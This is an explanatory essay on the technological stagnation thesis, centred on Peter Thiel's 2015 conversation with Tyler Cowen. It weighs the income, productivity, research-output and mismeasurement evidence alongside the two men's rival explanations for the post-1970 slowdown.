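# Peter Thiel's 2015 conversation with Tyler Cowen and their two accounts of technological stagnation

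## What is the stagnation thesis, and how did Thiel and Cowen come to share it?

The stagnation thesis is the claim that technological progress, and with it growth in living standards, has been markedly slower in rich countries since about 1970 than in the century before. Its defenders do not think that progress stopped. Much of the argument over the thesis is about how anyone could measure the pace of progress.

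Peter Thiel and Tyler Cowen are two of the best-known proponents of the stagnation thesis. Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal, was an early investor in Facebook and wrote *Zero to One*, a best-selling book about start-ups. Lichtenberg (2026) describes him as a close ally of President Donald Trump. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution. He also wrote *The Great Stagnation*, a short 2011 book that gave the slowdown its popular name.

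In 2015 Cowen started an interview series and chose Thiel as its first guest. They talked in front of an audience at George Mason, and Conversations with Tyler (2015) released the recording on 25 March. Cowen wanted quick exchanges about ideas rather than the usual business interview. The transcript, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, covers topics from oil prices and Japan to chess openings and the New Testament, and ends with a long round of audience questions. Cowen opened by asking how we were most likely to get out of stagnation, so he took the slowdown as given, and Thiel did not object. Their arguments that the slowdown happened at all are mostly in what they wrote and said about four years earlier.

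### The shared claim

The stagnation thesis is that there has been "a significant slowdown in scientific, technological, and economic progress" since about 1970, in the words of Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology (quoted in abramdemski and Ravid, 2021, *Stagnation*). Thiel and Cowen add that progress in computing hides this slowdown. Thiel told Cowen that the stagnation was in "the world of atoms, not bits". He said a lot had happened in computers and the internet, but not much in supersonic travel, space travel, energy or medicine. He and the chess champion Garry Kasparov had made the same point in the *Financial Times*, writing that real progress in information technology had "masked" relative stagnation elsewhere (quoted in Tunguz, 2013).

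Cowen's version focused more on everyday life. He wrote that, apart from "the seemingly magical internet", material life had not changed much since 1953. The economist Arnold Kling, at Econlib (2011), found this hard to believe. Cars broke down far more often in 1953, and a driver whose car did so had no phone, credit card or cash machine.

Part of the trouble was the word "stagnation". David Henderson, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, found no definition of it. According to Econlib (2011), Cowen clarified the main point in that winter's blog arguments, explaining that the median family was better off than thirty years before but had gained less over that period than over the previous thirty years.

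### Median income, and the trouble with it

Cowen's main evidence was the real income of the median American family, which grew quickly from 1945 to 1973 and slowly afterwards. Cowen wrote that the median family would have had over $90,000 a year if the earlier rate had continued. That roughly matches Bayesian Investor's *The Great Stagnation* (2018), which puts the shortfall at 50 percent, because $90,000 is one and a half times the roughly $60,000 that the median family actually earned at the end of the 2000s.

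Thiel relied on the same fact. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quotes an essay in which he called the "broad stagnation of real wages and incomes since 1973" the most important economic development of recent times. He used incomes as an indirect measure of technological progress because prosperity is easier to measure. Progress should make people more prosperous, so if incomes have barely risen, technology may have barely advanced either. He acknowledged that other factors could offset this effect.

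In a 2011 Econlib post, Cowen's colleague Bryan Caplan shared growth rates that the writer Brink Lindsey had compiled for the American economy. Real GDP per head grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1820 to 1870, 1.8 percent from 1870 to 1913, 1.6 percent from 1913 to 1950, 2.5 percent during the post-war boom from 1950 to 1973, and 1.9 percent from 1973 to 2007.

Lindsey read this as a return to normal after an unusual boom. On these numbers, the supposedly stagnant period beats every earlier one except the quarter-century just before it. Cowen replied in the comments that the slowdown at the median was "striking, not slight".

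Both men can be right. If GDP per head had kept growing at 2.5 percent a year after 1973 instead of 1.9, it would have been about 22 percent higher by 2007. Cowen puts the median family's shortfall at about 50 percent. Slower growth of the whole economy therefore explains about half of what the median family missed. The rest must have other causes, such as a larger share of income going to the top, smaller families, or employers paying more of each worker's compensation as health insurance.

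Henderson pressed this point hardest. Whatever explains the median must have hurt the typical family while leaving GDP per head fairly healthy, and a general slowdown in technology would be expected to drag down both. Cowen gave examples of recent inventions that mainly benefit people with higher incomes but, as Henderson noted, no aggregate data showing that this was the general pattern. Kling made a similar complaint at Econlib (2011). He saw no reason to trust only the bad median figures when the productivity figures looked good.

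Cowen answered that productivity does not measure how the typical household is doing, which is true, and that he did not believe the productivity figures either. Official statistics count much of what Americans spend on government, health care and schooling as output, whether or not the spending achieves much. Steve Randy Waldman, in Interfluidity's *On Tyler Cowen's "Great Stagnation"*, thought this was the deepest point in the book, but he was agnostic about whether slower technological progress was to blame.

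In 2015, an audience member asked Thiel about the concentration of wealth. "The issue is not inequality, the issue is much more stagnation," he said. He said people feel stagnation most in the cost of housing in San Francisco, which is an odd example, since he blamed that cost on politics and not on a shortage of inventions.

### Total factor productivity

A better test would ignore who receives the income. Economists have a candidate in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The standard formula is:

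output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. Say output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and capital's share is one third. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

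TFP is what remains after the subtraction, so it reflects better management, shifts between industries and any errors in the other numbers, as well as better technology. It is still useful here because it does not depend on how a country divides its income.

American total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.9 percent a year in the 1960s, according to the research that Reason cited in its piece on Thiel. The rate fell to 0.9 percent in the 1970s, recovered to 1.1 and 1.3 percent in the next two decades, and dropped to 0.7 percent in the 2000s. The turning points are clearer in government data grouped by when the pace changed rather than by decade. Growth in those data was about 1.9 percent a year for 1948–73, 0.5 percent for 1973–95 and 1.5 percent for the decade after that. The economist John Fernald, who maintains a widely used TFP series at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimated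 that the trend then fell back close to its 1973–95 pace. His *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014) dated the new slowdown to before the recession, which rules out the financial crisis as its cause.

I think the numbers themselves are a fairly strong answer to the critics. If total factor productivity (TFP) had kept growing at its 1960s rate for the next forty years, the same labour and capital would have produced roughly 40 percent more in 2010 than they did.

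That gap does not depend on how income was distributed. It is also larger than the gap in GDP per head, because Americans made up for some of the lost productivity by working more. A reader commenting on Caplan's post noted that the share of women aged 25 to 54 in the workforce rose from around 40 percent in the late 1950s to about 75 percent. Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013) quotes Lindsey's later account of the same pattern, in which growth per head stayed near 2 percent for over a century even though its components (hours, skills, capital and TFP) varied.

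So the TFP series supports a real slowdown, but it does not support the $90,000 figure, because it cannot explain why the median family did worse than the average.

It also makes the phrase "the century before" seem questionable. Output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, and more than a percentage point slower both in the three decades before 1920 and in the decades after 1970. The slowdown is clear when compared with the mid-twentieth century, but much harder to see when compared with the late nineteenth.

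The blog post *About that TFP stagnation* (2011) splits Fernald's TFP series into durable goods, such as cars and machinery, and everything else, including services. In durable goods, TFP nearly doubled in the 26 years to 1973, growing at under 2.7 percent a year, and more than doubled in the 15 years from 1994, growing at over 4.7 percent. In the rest of the economy, TFP growth had weakened by the mid-1960s and then almost stopped. Cowen replied that the economy was shifting into slower-growing sectors, but the durable share had held steady at about 20 percent. At 4.7 percent growth, that fifth of the economy adds roughly 0.9 points a year to the total, close to all the TFP growth of the period. The stagnation was therefore narrower than the one Cowen described but more severe, because the other four-fifths added almost nothing.

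### Travel speeds and other physical measures

Thiel did not trust statistics alone and preferred evidence people could see. His favourite example was the speed of travel. For centuries people had travelled ever faster, by sailing ship, railway, car and aeroplane, but the supersonic Concorde left service in 2003. Thiel's "The End of the Future" (2011) sets this beside a 1964 magazine cover that asked who would fly its readers at 2,000 miles an hour. O'Reilly's *Innovation*, which reaches the opposite conclusion, lists his other signs of stagnation, including slower gains in farm productivity and American life expectancy, and fewer new drugs in development.

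Thiel also liked to rerun the bet that the economist Julian Simon made with the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980. Simon bet that a basket of metals would get cheaper over ten years, and he won. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* records Thiel's version, which repeats the bet for every ten-year period and has Ehrlich winning each one since 1994.

These measures are vivid and avoid the problems of price indices and family size, but they are hand-picked. Few people flew on Concorde, so for ordinary passengers speed had levelled off decades earlier and did not fall. Metal prices depend on demand as well as technology, and China's boom pushed demand up. Thiel was also inconsistent about life expectancy. When he estimated his own lifespan for Cowen in 2015, he extrapolated from a steady gain of 2.2 to 2.5 years per decade since 1840.

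Waldman's essay cautions more generally against confusing a lack of transformative inventions with slow growth. The early industrial revolution mostly gave consumers familiar goods, such as cloth, at lower prices, and nobody calls it a time of low growth. Waldman suspected that Cowen was really missing the inventions that remake daily life, like electric light and the car. Thiel's supersonic jets belong in the same category. A shortage of such inventions is a real loss, but it is different from slow productivity growth, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

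### Who influenced whom

Thiel, an investor, and Cowen, an economist, looked at the same decades and reached the same conclusion, but the order of events shows that they did not reach it independently.

*Innovation Interrupted* (Mandel, 2009) is the earliest of the relevant texts. In this long *BusinessWeek* article, published in June 2009, the economist Michael Mandel discussed why the breakthroughs that people expected in 1998 had mostly failed to reach the market. He pointed out that regulators had not yet approved a single gene therapy. American trade in advanced technology had gone from a $30 billion surplus in 1998 to a $53 billion deficit in 2007, and the real earnings of workers with a bachelor's degree had risen by just 0.4 percent over that period. Mandel admitted that each of these indicators had flaws, and 1998 was a flattering year to start from because a stock-market bubble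 was under way. His claim was also smaller than the stagnation thesis, since it covered about a decade and he expected many of the delayed technologies to arrive.

His account of the financial crisis carried over. He argued that Americans had borrowed against a richer future, and that the innovations that would have paid for it did not come. Thiel was saying much the same by January 2011, when Kling quoted an interview with him at Econlib (2011) in which he said that a credit crisis happens when technological progress falls short of what people expected. A chapter of Cowen's book makes a similar argument.

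Kling joked that Thiel must have seen an advance copy of Cowen's book. A reader objected on 20 January that Thiel had been making the argument before Cowen. Cowen then commented that he had credited Thiel in the book and dedicated it to him, "so am I a Thielian?" In *Ask and ye shall receive*, his announcement on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that the dedication was to both Mandel and Thiel, "two major influences on some of the arguments". In the book itself, he calls Thiel "an acute observer of our modern economy", as Dourado notes in *The Great Stagnation, a Straussian reading*.

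The book came out on 25 January 2011 as a four-dollar ebook of about 15,000 words. The day before, Thousand Nations' *Innovation Shortfall, Low Hanging Fruit, and the Frontiers of Knowledge* (2011) referred to a "Thiel-Cowen thesis" and directed readers to a talk and a newspaper interview in which Thiel had made the case. Thiel's own full statement, "The End of the Future," appeared in *National Review* on 3 October 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?* The slogan that Cowen quoted back to him in 2015 comes from the online manifesto of Thiel's venture-capital firm, Founders Fund. *No Death no taxes* gives it as "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters."

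Cowen therefore knew Thiel's ideas before his own book was published, and he said so at the time. It is harder to tell whether Cowen in turn influenced Thiel's essay nine months later. Their agreement adds little to the evidence for a slowdown, which has to rest on the productivity figures. The two have stayed close since, and Westpac's *Tyler Cowen, the man who wants to know everything* lists Thiel among the backers of Cowen's grant programmes. Their differences are more informative, and the largest is over why progress slowed.

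## Why did progress slow, and what could end it?

In *The Great Stagnation*, Cowen argued that progress slowed because America ran out of the easy gains that had driven its growth. He called these gains low-hanging fruit and named three kinds: free land, technological breakthroughs and "smart but uneducated kids". In a passage that the review *Not so stagnant* quotes, he wrote that they had been disappearing for forty years while Americans carried on as if they were still there.

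### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Land is the simplest case and the weakest. Until the end of the nineteenth century, people could get American farmland cheaply or for nothing, but the gain ended once they had settled it. In his review for the Cato Institute, Henderson noted that Cowen gave no data on this. Henderson found that rents made up 6.4 or 8.3 percent of American national income in the first decade of the twentieth century, depending on the source, but only 2.2 percent in 2009. Land seems to matter much less than it did. The dates are a bigger problem, because the cheap land was mostly gone by 1900 and America's fastest growth came later.

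Cowen's account of technology is mostly about how inventions spread. Electricity, cars, radio and flush toilets raised living standards year after year while households were acquiring them. Once almost every household has a flush toilet, people still benefit from it, but it no longer adds to growth. Keeping up the old pace would take new inventions of similar importance, and Cowen told *National Review* that, apart from the internet, there had not been one for quite some time (Shaffer, 2011).

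He also cited a count by the physicist Jonathan Huebner, in which innovations per person peaked in 1873. Henderson objected to dividing by population. An invention doesn't become less useful to one person when other people use it too. Huebner's ratio fell by about 60 percent while world population quadrupled, so the number of innovations per year rose by about 60 percent (0.4 × 4 = 1.6).

The case is strongest on schooling. In 1900 only 6.4 percent of Americans of high-school age graduated, and one American in 400 went to college. The graduation rate reached about 80 percent in the late 1960s and had slipped to about 74 percent by the time Cowen wrote. A country can make a gain that large only once. Also, someone who missed out on school in 1900 was often easy to teach and might have been brilliant, whereas someone who misses out now is usually hard to teach. Henderson found the schooling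 argument more persuasive than the rest, and the timing fits, since the graduation rate stopped rising just before growth slowed.

Cowen told Shaffer that the slowdown was "not a tale of villains." He thought progress had become hard partly because earlier progress had gone so well.

The subtitle of Cowen's book says that America will "(eventually)" feel better, but his reasons were fairly loose. He saw "local diminishing returns" and expected new scientific breakthroughs, probably within his lifetime. Electricity had taken decades to transform the economy, and he thought the internet would be similar. He also expected large gains once Chinese science reached the frontier and started to produce ideas that Americans could use. Having more researchers at the frontier is a real mechanism for progress, but Cowen based the rest of his case on precedent and gave no specific date.

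Cowen's chief remedy was to raise the social status of scientists. He told Shaffer that Americans should be more like Singaporeans in this respect, but that people have to believe it themselves, and a president handing out medals on television would be "barking up the wrong tree". In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Tim Harford on The Great Stagnation* (2011), the economist Tim Harford thought this a good idea but asked how anyone would do it. Cowen was more concrete about schools, where he wanted to fire the worst 10 or 15 percent of teachers.

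Henderson was also disappointed that Cowen had not discussed deregulation or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. He wrote that the best way to respect innovators is to stop making them beg the government for approval. Thiel's account of the slowdown starts with this kind of regulation.

### Rules, failure and conformity

In the 2015 Conversations with Tyler, Thiel's first explanation for the slowdown was that governments regulate atoms, meaning physical technology, but not bits, meaning software. He said that starting a software company costs perhaps $100,000, while getting a new drug through the FDA costs around a billion. He asked the audience to imagine the FDA regulating video games and requiring developers to run trials showing that each game was not addictive or bad for the brain.

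These were round numbers from a live conversation, and they aren't directly comparable, because the $100,000 pays for an attempt and the billion for a finished product with official approval. Even without the FDA, a company would still have to spend part of the billion on trials to find out whether its drug worked.

Thiel does not want to abolish safety tests. A few weeks before the conversation, he told an audience that they were a good idea in theory but too strict in practice, and that "You would not be able to invent the polio vaccine today" (Fortune, 2015). He wanted companies to be free to sell a drug that was 90 percent as effective as the best one but cost $1 a pill instead of $10. Asked for one major change to the federal government, he chose reforming the FDA.

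Thiel thinks regulation also slows progress indirectly, through what he calls hysteresis, in which an effect outlasts its cause. When a field has failed for years, talented people avoid it, so it keeps failing. He told Cowen that no "halfway sane parent" would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering. In software, by contrast, each success drew in more people. If he is right, loosening the rules would not be enough on its own, and a stuck field would also need a visible success to persuade people to come back.

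Thiel's complaint about conformity is harder to assess. He said that many successful founders in Silicon Valley seem to have a mild form of Asperger's syndrome. He took this as a criticism of everyone else, because people with ordinary social skills notice that their idea sounds odd and drop it before they have worked it out. He worried that the pressure to conform had grown since the 1950s and 1960s, though he admitted that it is hard to measure. But the 1950s were notorious for conformity, and Cowen himself pictured the men of 1957 in white shirts and starched collars. Those were also very good years for productivity, which makes Thiel's claim awkward for a believer in stagnation.

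Thiel said that science was once done by scattered, eccentric scientists, and that the government sped up their work from the 1930s to the 1960s by giving them a lot of money. But he argued that the money also made science political, and that people who were good at writing grant applications gradually displaced people who were good at research. In an interview with The Harvard Salient (2026), he gave the example of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the 1950s and 1960s, he said, it was "one person who knew 20 great people" and gave them money. In the 1970s that came to seem arbitrary, and the agency switched to formal applications with peer review. Government funding would then explain both the boom and the slowdown, since funding can speed up research quickly, while a bad way of choosing scientists does its damage over a generation.

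### Nature or culture?

In an interview with Comment magazine, Thiel divided people who accept that technology has stagnated into two sides. The "nature" side thinks discoveries have become harder to make, while the "culture" or "nurture" side thinks people have changed. He put Cowen on the nature side, and himself and the economist Edmund Phelps on the culture side. Phelps thinks people learned today's fear of risk fairly recently.

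Thiel also thought the nature view leads to austerity, because people who expect no growth start fighting over what exists. His examples were Donald Trump, who wanted to keep immigrants away from a fixed number of jobs, and Bernie Sanders, who wanted to redistribute a fixed amount of wealth. This criticism is unfair to Cowen, who told Shaffer that trade with China was "not a zero-sum game" and that he considered himself an optimist.

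Thiel's best argument that culture slowed progress is the regulatory double standard. In a 2014 interview with the commentator Bill Kristol, titled *Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that the part of technology that kept advancing was lightly regulated. He has also argued that people prefer to blame nature because it excuses them, saying in 2026 that those who failed want to believe "the fault was in the stars, not in themselves". He may well be right about their motives, but the nature explanation could still be correct, and as an investor who dislikes regulation, Thiel has his own reasons to prefer the cultural one.

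Thiel does not claim to be certain. He told The Harvard Salient that the causes are "over-determined", which he called a cop-out, and that he leans towards nurture. He probably means only that there are many causes, which leaves more room for reform than the strict sense of the term. In the strict sense, each cause would be enough on its own to keep progress slow, so fixing the FDA would achieve little.

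Thiel's cultural explanation also allows such a long lag that almost any earlier event could be the cause. He traces the fear of technology to the atomic bomb, yet progress stayed fast for another 25 years. He explains the delay by saying that culture shapes people in childhood, and that the baby boomers grew up on Dr. Seuss instead of Tintin and the Hardy Boys.

Cowen's questions in 2015 went beyond the position Thiel had attributed to him. He asked whether Americans had become too complacent to attempt another Manhattan Project or Apollo programme. He mentioned writers who blame the decline of mainline Protestantism, the long-established churches that once shaped much of American public life, and wondered whether the country was in a downward spiral. Thiel replied that it was possible, but that people could always do something at the margins.

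Two years later Cowen made the cultural case at book length in *The Complacent Class*. The book describes Americans as content with modest achievements and working harder to protect small gains than to make large ones, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Tyler Cowen and the Fallacy of American Laziness* (2017). The reviewer disagreed, arguing that most Americans work hard, and regretted the loss of the earlier book's emphasis on recovery. Cowen instead predicted a "great reset", a crisis that the country would lack the resources and flexibility to handle. During the pandemic he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had thought the reset was five to ten years off, but that it had arrived.

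The change was smaller than it looks. In 2011 Cowen had already told Shaffer that respect for scientists was declining, and that many young men were less ambitious because life was comfortable and the internet gave them nearly free fun. In January 2017, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Patrick Collison has a Few Questions for Tyler*, he said that economists understand the causes of growth very poorly and that much of the answer is "ultimately cultural". The two causes can also reinforce each other. Easy gains can make people comfortable, and comfortable people take fewer risks just when the remaining discoveries require more.

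### Asking for a number

In the 2015 conversation, Thiel and Cowen disagreed most sharply about how the stagnation might end. Cowen asked which breakthrough would end it, and Thiel chose technologies on the boundary between bits and atoms, such as self-driving cars. Cowen then asked for one impersonal indicator he could use, after a long nap, to tell that the great stagnation was over.

Thiel said that whether stagnation ends depends on what people do. He rejected the idea that the future is a film one can sit back and watch with popcorn, and said that if everyone takes a nap, "the great stagnation is never going to end". He had the same objection to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose charts show progress accelerating more or less by itself.

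This is a good answer, but Cowen had asked a different question. He wanted a sign that would show stagnation had ended. Such a sign would not imply that the end was inevitable or that people's efforts made no difference, so someone who believes that the outcome is entirely up to us could still want one.

In 2026 Thiel told The Harvard Salient that people can measure progress by aircraft speeds, cures for cancer or GDP per head, but that "it has to be measurable". He suspects that anyone who appeals to happiness instead has secretly accepted that measurable progress is lacking. Cowen had openly accepted this in 2011, when he told Shaffer that society was growing faster than expected in happiness and slower in jobs and revenue. This worried him because governments had borrowed against the expected revenue and happiness is harder to tax.

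A reasonable indicator that stagnation had ended would be total factor productivity growing at its post-war rate for well over a decade, long enough to rule out another brief revival like that of the 1990s.

Thiel had little hope that government would restart progress. He said that a letter from Einstein would get lost in the White House mail room today, and that nobody could repeat Apollo. He estimated that at most 35 members of Congress had any technical training. He also blamed officials for backing Solyndra, a solar company that made cylindrical panels and went bankrupt. To catch the same direct sunlight as a flat panel 2*r* wide, a cylinder of radius *r* needs a surface 2π*r* wide, so it uses about three times as much material, although Solyndra's tubes also caught light reflected from the roof.

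He looked instead to companies that could coordinate large projects, and named SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX has been a good choice. Nine months after the interview was released, it landed an orbital rocket booster for the first time, in a field that had seemed stuck for decades. But Thiel had told Kristol that deregulation under George W. Bush probably helped SpaceX get started, and that medicine could hardly advance without a less onerous FDA. A company that needs permission before it can sell anything can't grow quickly before politicians respond, as a company like Uber can.

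Around 2020 Thiel invested his own money in psychedelic medicines, partly because patients can tell whether they have taken one. That defeats a double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors are supposed to know who got the real drug. By his account, the FDA saw what the companies were doing and became stricter about safety instead. He still puts his hopes in the private sector, though he concedes it is not great at basic research.

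### Falling output per researcher

The best-known evidence that discoveries are getting harder comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from a simple relationship in many models of long-run growth:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. The economists studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found a sharp fall in all of them. Their clearest example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a summary quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*. That is a fall of about 5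 percent a year, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

"Productivity" is used here in an unusual sense that counts every doubling equally, whether a chip goes from two thousand transistors to four thousand or from two billion to four billion. Anyone who considers the later doubling a greater achievement will think researchers have done better than these figures suggest.

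Thiel has a rougher version of the same calculation. He told The Harvard Salient that universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science is advancing as fast as it did then, the average scientist must be 99 percent less productive. The arithmetic is correct, and a 99 percent fall over a century means productivity halves about every 15 years, close to the rate that Bloom and his colleagues found. But an average can fall without any individual getting worse. If the most gifted people were already becoming scientists in the 1920s, the less gifted people who have joined them since would lower the average, much as Cowen's marginal student does.

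Both explanations fit the fall in output per researcher. Each discovery could take more work, or universities could be choosing the wrong people or making them spend too much time on applications. The chip example is more useful because Thiel treats computing as the lightly regulated sector, and research productivity fell steeply there too, so regulation cannot fully explain the decline. Conformity could still be part of it, since chip companies hire from the same universities as everyone else.

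Harder discoveries do not by themselves explain a slowdown, either. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas get harder to find while people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. Growth has sped up over the long run, so people's ability to find ideas has usually improved faster than the difficulty has increased. Something must have changed that balance around 1970, and harder discoveries are only one possible cause.

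The newest evidence fits the nature explanation less well. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and separated two steps that earlier work had combined, turning research into ideas and turning ideas into growth. Patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and that link stayed fairly steady. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined.

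This is consistent with Thiel's remark in 2026 that there are plenty of good ideas and that getting them past the regulators is the hard part. It fits less well with his story about grant-writers, though that story was more about universities than firms. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because a firm can split one invention into several patents. The 45 years of data also cannot show what changed around 1970, because they start after the change.

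Comparing countries should help, because regulations vary between them while the laws of physics do not. In a 2011 Econlib post, Kling judged that Europe had done no better than America on innovation, and guessed the same about median income. Harford likewise thought that Cowen's argument applied to western Europe and would be familiar in Japan. These judgments count against any purely American cause, including the FDA and the decline of American Protestantism. They also count against the loss of free land as a cause, because Europe had no frontier to use up. But European governments regulate heavily too, and the FDA affects what European drug companies develop because they want to sell in America.

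A narrower comparison, of how long different countries take to build the same nuclear reactor design, would be more informative. Thiel complains that a reactor takes 15 years to build instead of two. If one country builds the same design several times faster than another, nature cannot be the reason. Testing his claim about grants would require an experiment. A funder would let a few well-connected people pick scientists, as DARPA once did, give the same amount to other scientists through peer review, and compare the two groups' discoveries twenty years later.

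## Did computing escape the slowdown?

Thiel's argument about regulation assumes that computing escaped the slowdown in physical technology. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) dates this contrast between "bits" and "atoms" to about 2008, when Thiel began drawing it in essays, talks and debates.

In Comment's *Hope in the Valley*, Thiel said that a lot depends on what people mean by "technology". Someone who lived from 1870 to 1950 saw cars and jets replace horses, and saw plastics, household appliances and indoor plumbing arrive. Over the past forty-five years, he said, progress had been mostly in computing, which would explain why "technology" now usually means information technology.

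Thiel was less optimistic about computers in his 2011 essay "The End of the Future". *Whither Hence?* (Pollack, 2011) reprints long passages from it, including one where Thiel calls computers "the single great hope for the technological future", but only "by default". A mobile phone in 2011 had more computing power than the whole Apollo programme in 1969. Thiel wondered whether still more powerful computers would create new kinds of wealth or mostly help people fight over the old kinds. He thought progress in computers and failure in energy had roughly cancelled each other out since 1973, leaving wages flat.

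The timing doesn't fit an explanation based on oil prices, which collapsed in 1986 and stayed fairly low for most of the next fifteen years. Computers kept improving during that period, yet productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995. A simpler explanation is that computing was too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity growth.

### How a fast sector can leave the total slow

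Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Suppose a fast sector produces 10 percent of output and its productivity grows by 8 percent a year, while productivity in the other 90 percent grows by 0.5 percent. Overall growth is roughly the average of the two, weighted by their shares of output:

(0.10 × 8%) + (0.90 × 0.5%) = 0.8% + 0.45% = 1.25%

An economy can contain a fast-growing industry and still grow slowly. If a sector that makes up 10 percent of output grows at 8 percent and the rest of the economy grows at 0.5 percent, overall growth is 1.25 percent (0.8 + 0.45). If the fast sector expands to 30 percent of output, overall growth rises to 2.75 percent (2.4 + 0.35). If it stays at 10 percent but its methods raise growth in the rest of the economy to 1.5 percent, overall growth is 2.15 percent (0.8 + 1.35). Without that improvement elsewhere, the fast sector would have to grow at 17 percent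 to produce the same overall growth.

Expanding the fast sector is hard because rapid productivity growth usually makes its products cheaper, so its share of output rises only if people buy a great deal more of them. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, report that U.S. production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent by 2014, as imports replaced domestic products.

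### Cowen's free internet

Cowen agreed that the internet was a real advance, but he argued in *The Great Stagnation* that people get much of its value as free enjoyment, which produces little revenue and few jobs. In a passage that Slate quotes, he wrote that "the big technological gains are coming in revenue-deficient sectors". In the example above, a sector's weight is its share of output at market prices, so a free service has almost no weight, however much people enjoy it.

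Cowen judged the internet's effect on jobs by how many people internet companies employed. According to a review at dagblog, his book said that Google, Facebook, eBay and Twitter together employed fewer than 40,000 people. A 2011 report by PBS NewsHour, which interviewed Cowen, put Google's workforce at 20,000 and Twitter's at 300. The dagblog reviewer called the choice of companies cherry-picking, and the figures leave out people who use the internet in jobs elsewhere.

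Computing companies' small payrolls are also odd evidence for a technological slowdown, because labour productivity is output per hour, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of people with a few thousand workers may be extremely productive. The small payrolls are more relevant to the median family's income, since few workers share directly in the companies' success.

Low revenue also led Cowen to worry that governments had borrowed against money that would not arrive. Henderson, in his Cato Institute review, answered that cheap entertainment and communication help people stay out of debt. The Money Illusion's *Review of The Great Stagnation* argued that if real output doubles while revenue stays the same, prices must have halved, so policymakers could let total spending double and people could repay what they owe.

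That works for goods whose falling prices appear in the official indices. If the gains come as free services outside GDP, doubling total spending would double the price of everything people pay for, and lenders would bear the loss. Cowen's worry about debt is therefore still valid, but it concerns who gets paid and isn't evidence that technology slowed.

### Does GDP miss the free goods?

Someone could accept Cowen's description of the internet and still conclude that the slowdown is an illusion, if economic statistics miss enough of the internet's benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson, then an economist at MIT, told Slate that the music industry was disappearing from GDP because people had stopped buying CDs, although they were listening to more music than before. In a 2016 column on the Mercatus Center site, Cowen attributed a broader version of this argument to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen,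 who said that standard measures of wages and productivity miss significant benefits from information technology.

The economist Chad Syverson calculated how much output official statistics would have to miss to explain the productivity slowdown. American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), Syverson used a measure for the whole economy that slowed slightly less, by 0.324 percentage points a quarter. Without that slowdown, output after 43 quarters would have been 15 percent higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion a year. In later slides, Syverson put the difference at about $3 trillion.

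The smaller figure is $8,400 per American. Mismeasurement could explain the whole slowdown only if new technology gave the average person that much more unpriced benefit in 2015 than in 2004.

Syverson updated other economists' estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Estimates based on household spending on broadband ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion a year. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow had instead used the time people spend online, reasoning that people who spend hours on the internet must value it even if they pay little for it. Syverson applied their method generously, pricing every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. Even so, the gain since 2004 was $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

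Syverson also compared 30 advanced economies and found that productivity growth had slowed in all of them except Spain. If unmeasured digital services were the cause, the measured slowdown should be larger in countries where more households have broadband or the technology sector is larger. He found no reliable relationship with either. Cowen featured this result in his column. In Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016), he answered "not really" to the question of whether an undervalued tech sector explains the slowdown.

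Two more checks suggested that mismeasurement does not explain the slowdown. To account for all the missing output, the digital industries would need to have grown about six times as much as the 64 percent in the official data. And if companies were paying workers to make things they then gave away, measured national income should exceed measured national output. Income did exceed output after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and it came from profits rather than wages.

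Byrne and colleagues tried to correct the statistics by re-estimating the prices of computers, communications equipment and software, and by counting more kinds of intangible investment. Their corrections added about 0.5 points a year to labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only about 0.2 points afterwards, which made the slowdown 0.3 points larger. The price errors had mattered more in the earlier period, when America made more of its own computers.

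They left most of the value of free services out of productivity on principle. When a parent spends free time playing football with the children, GDP includes the purchased ball but not the enjoyment, and they treated an hour on Facebook the same way. Counting the time-based gains from free services would add only about 0.3 points a year, against a slowdown of about 1.75 points.

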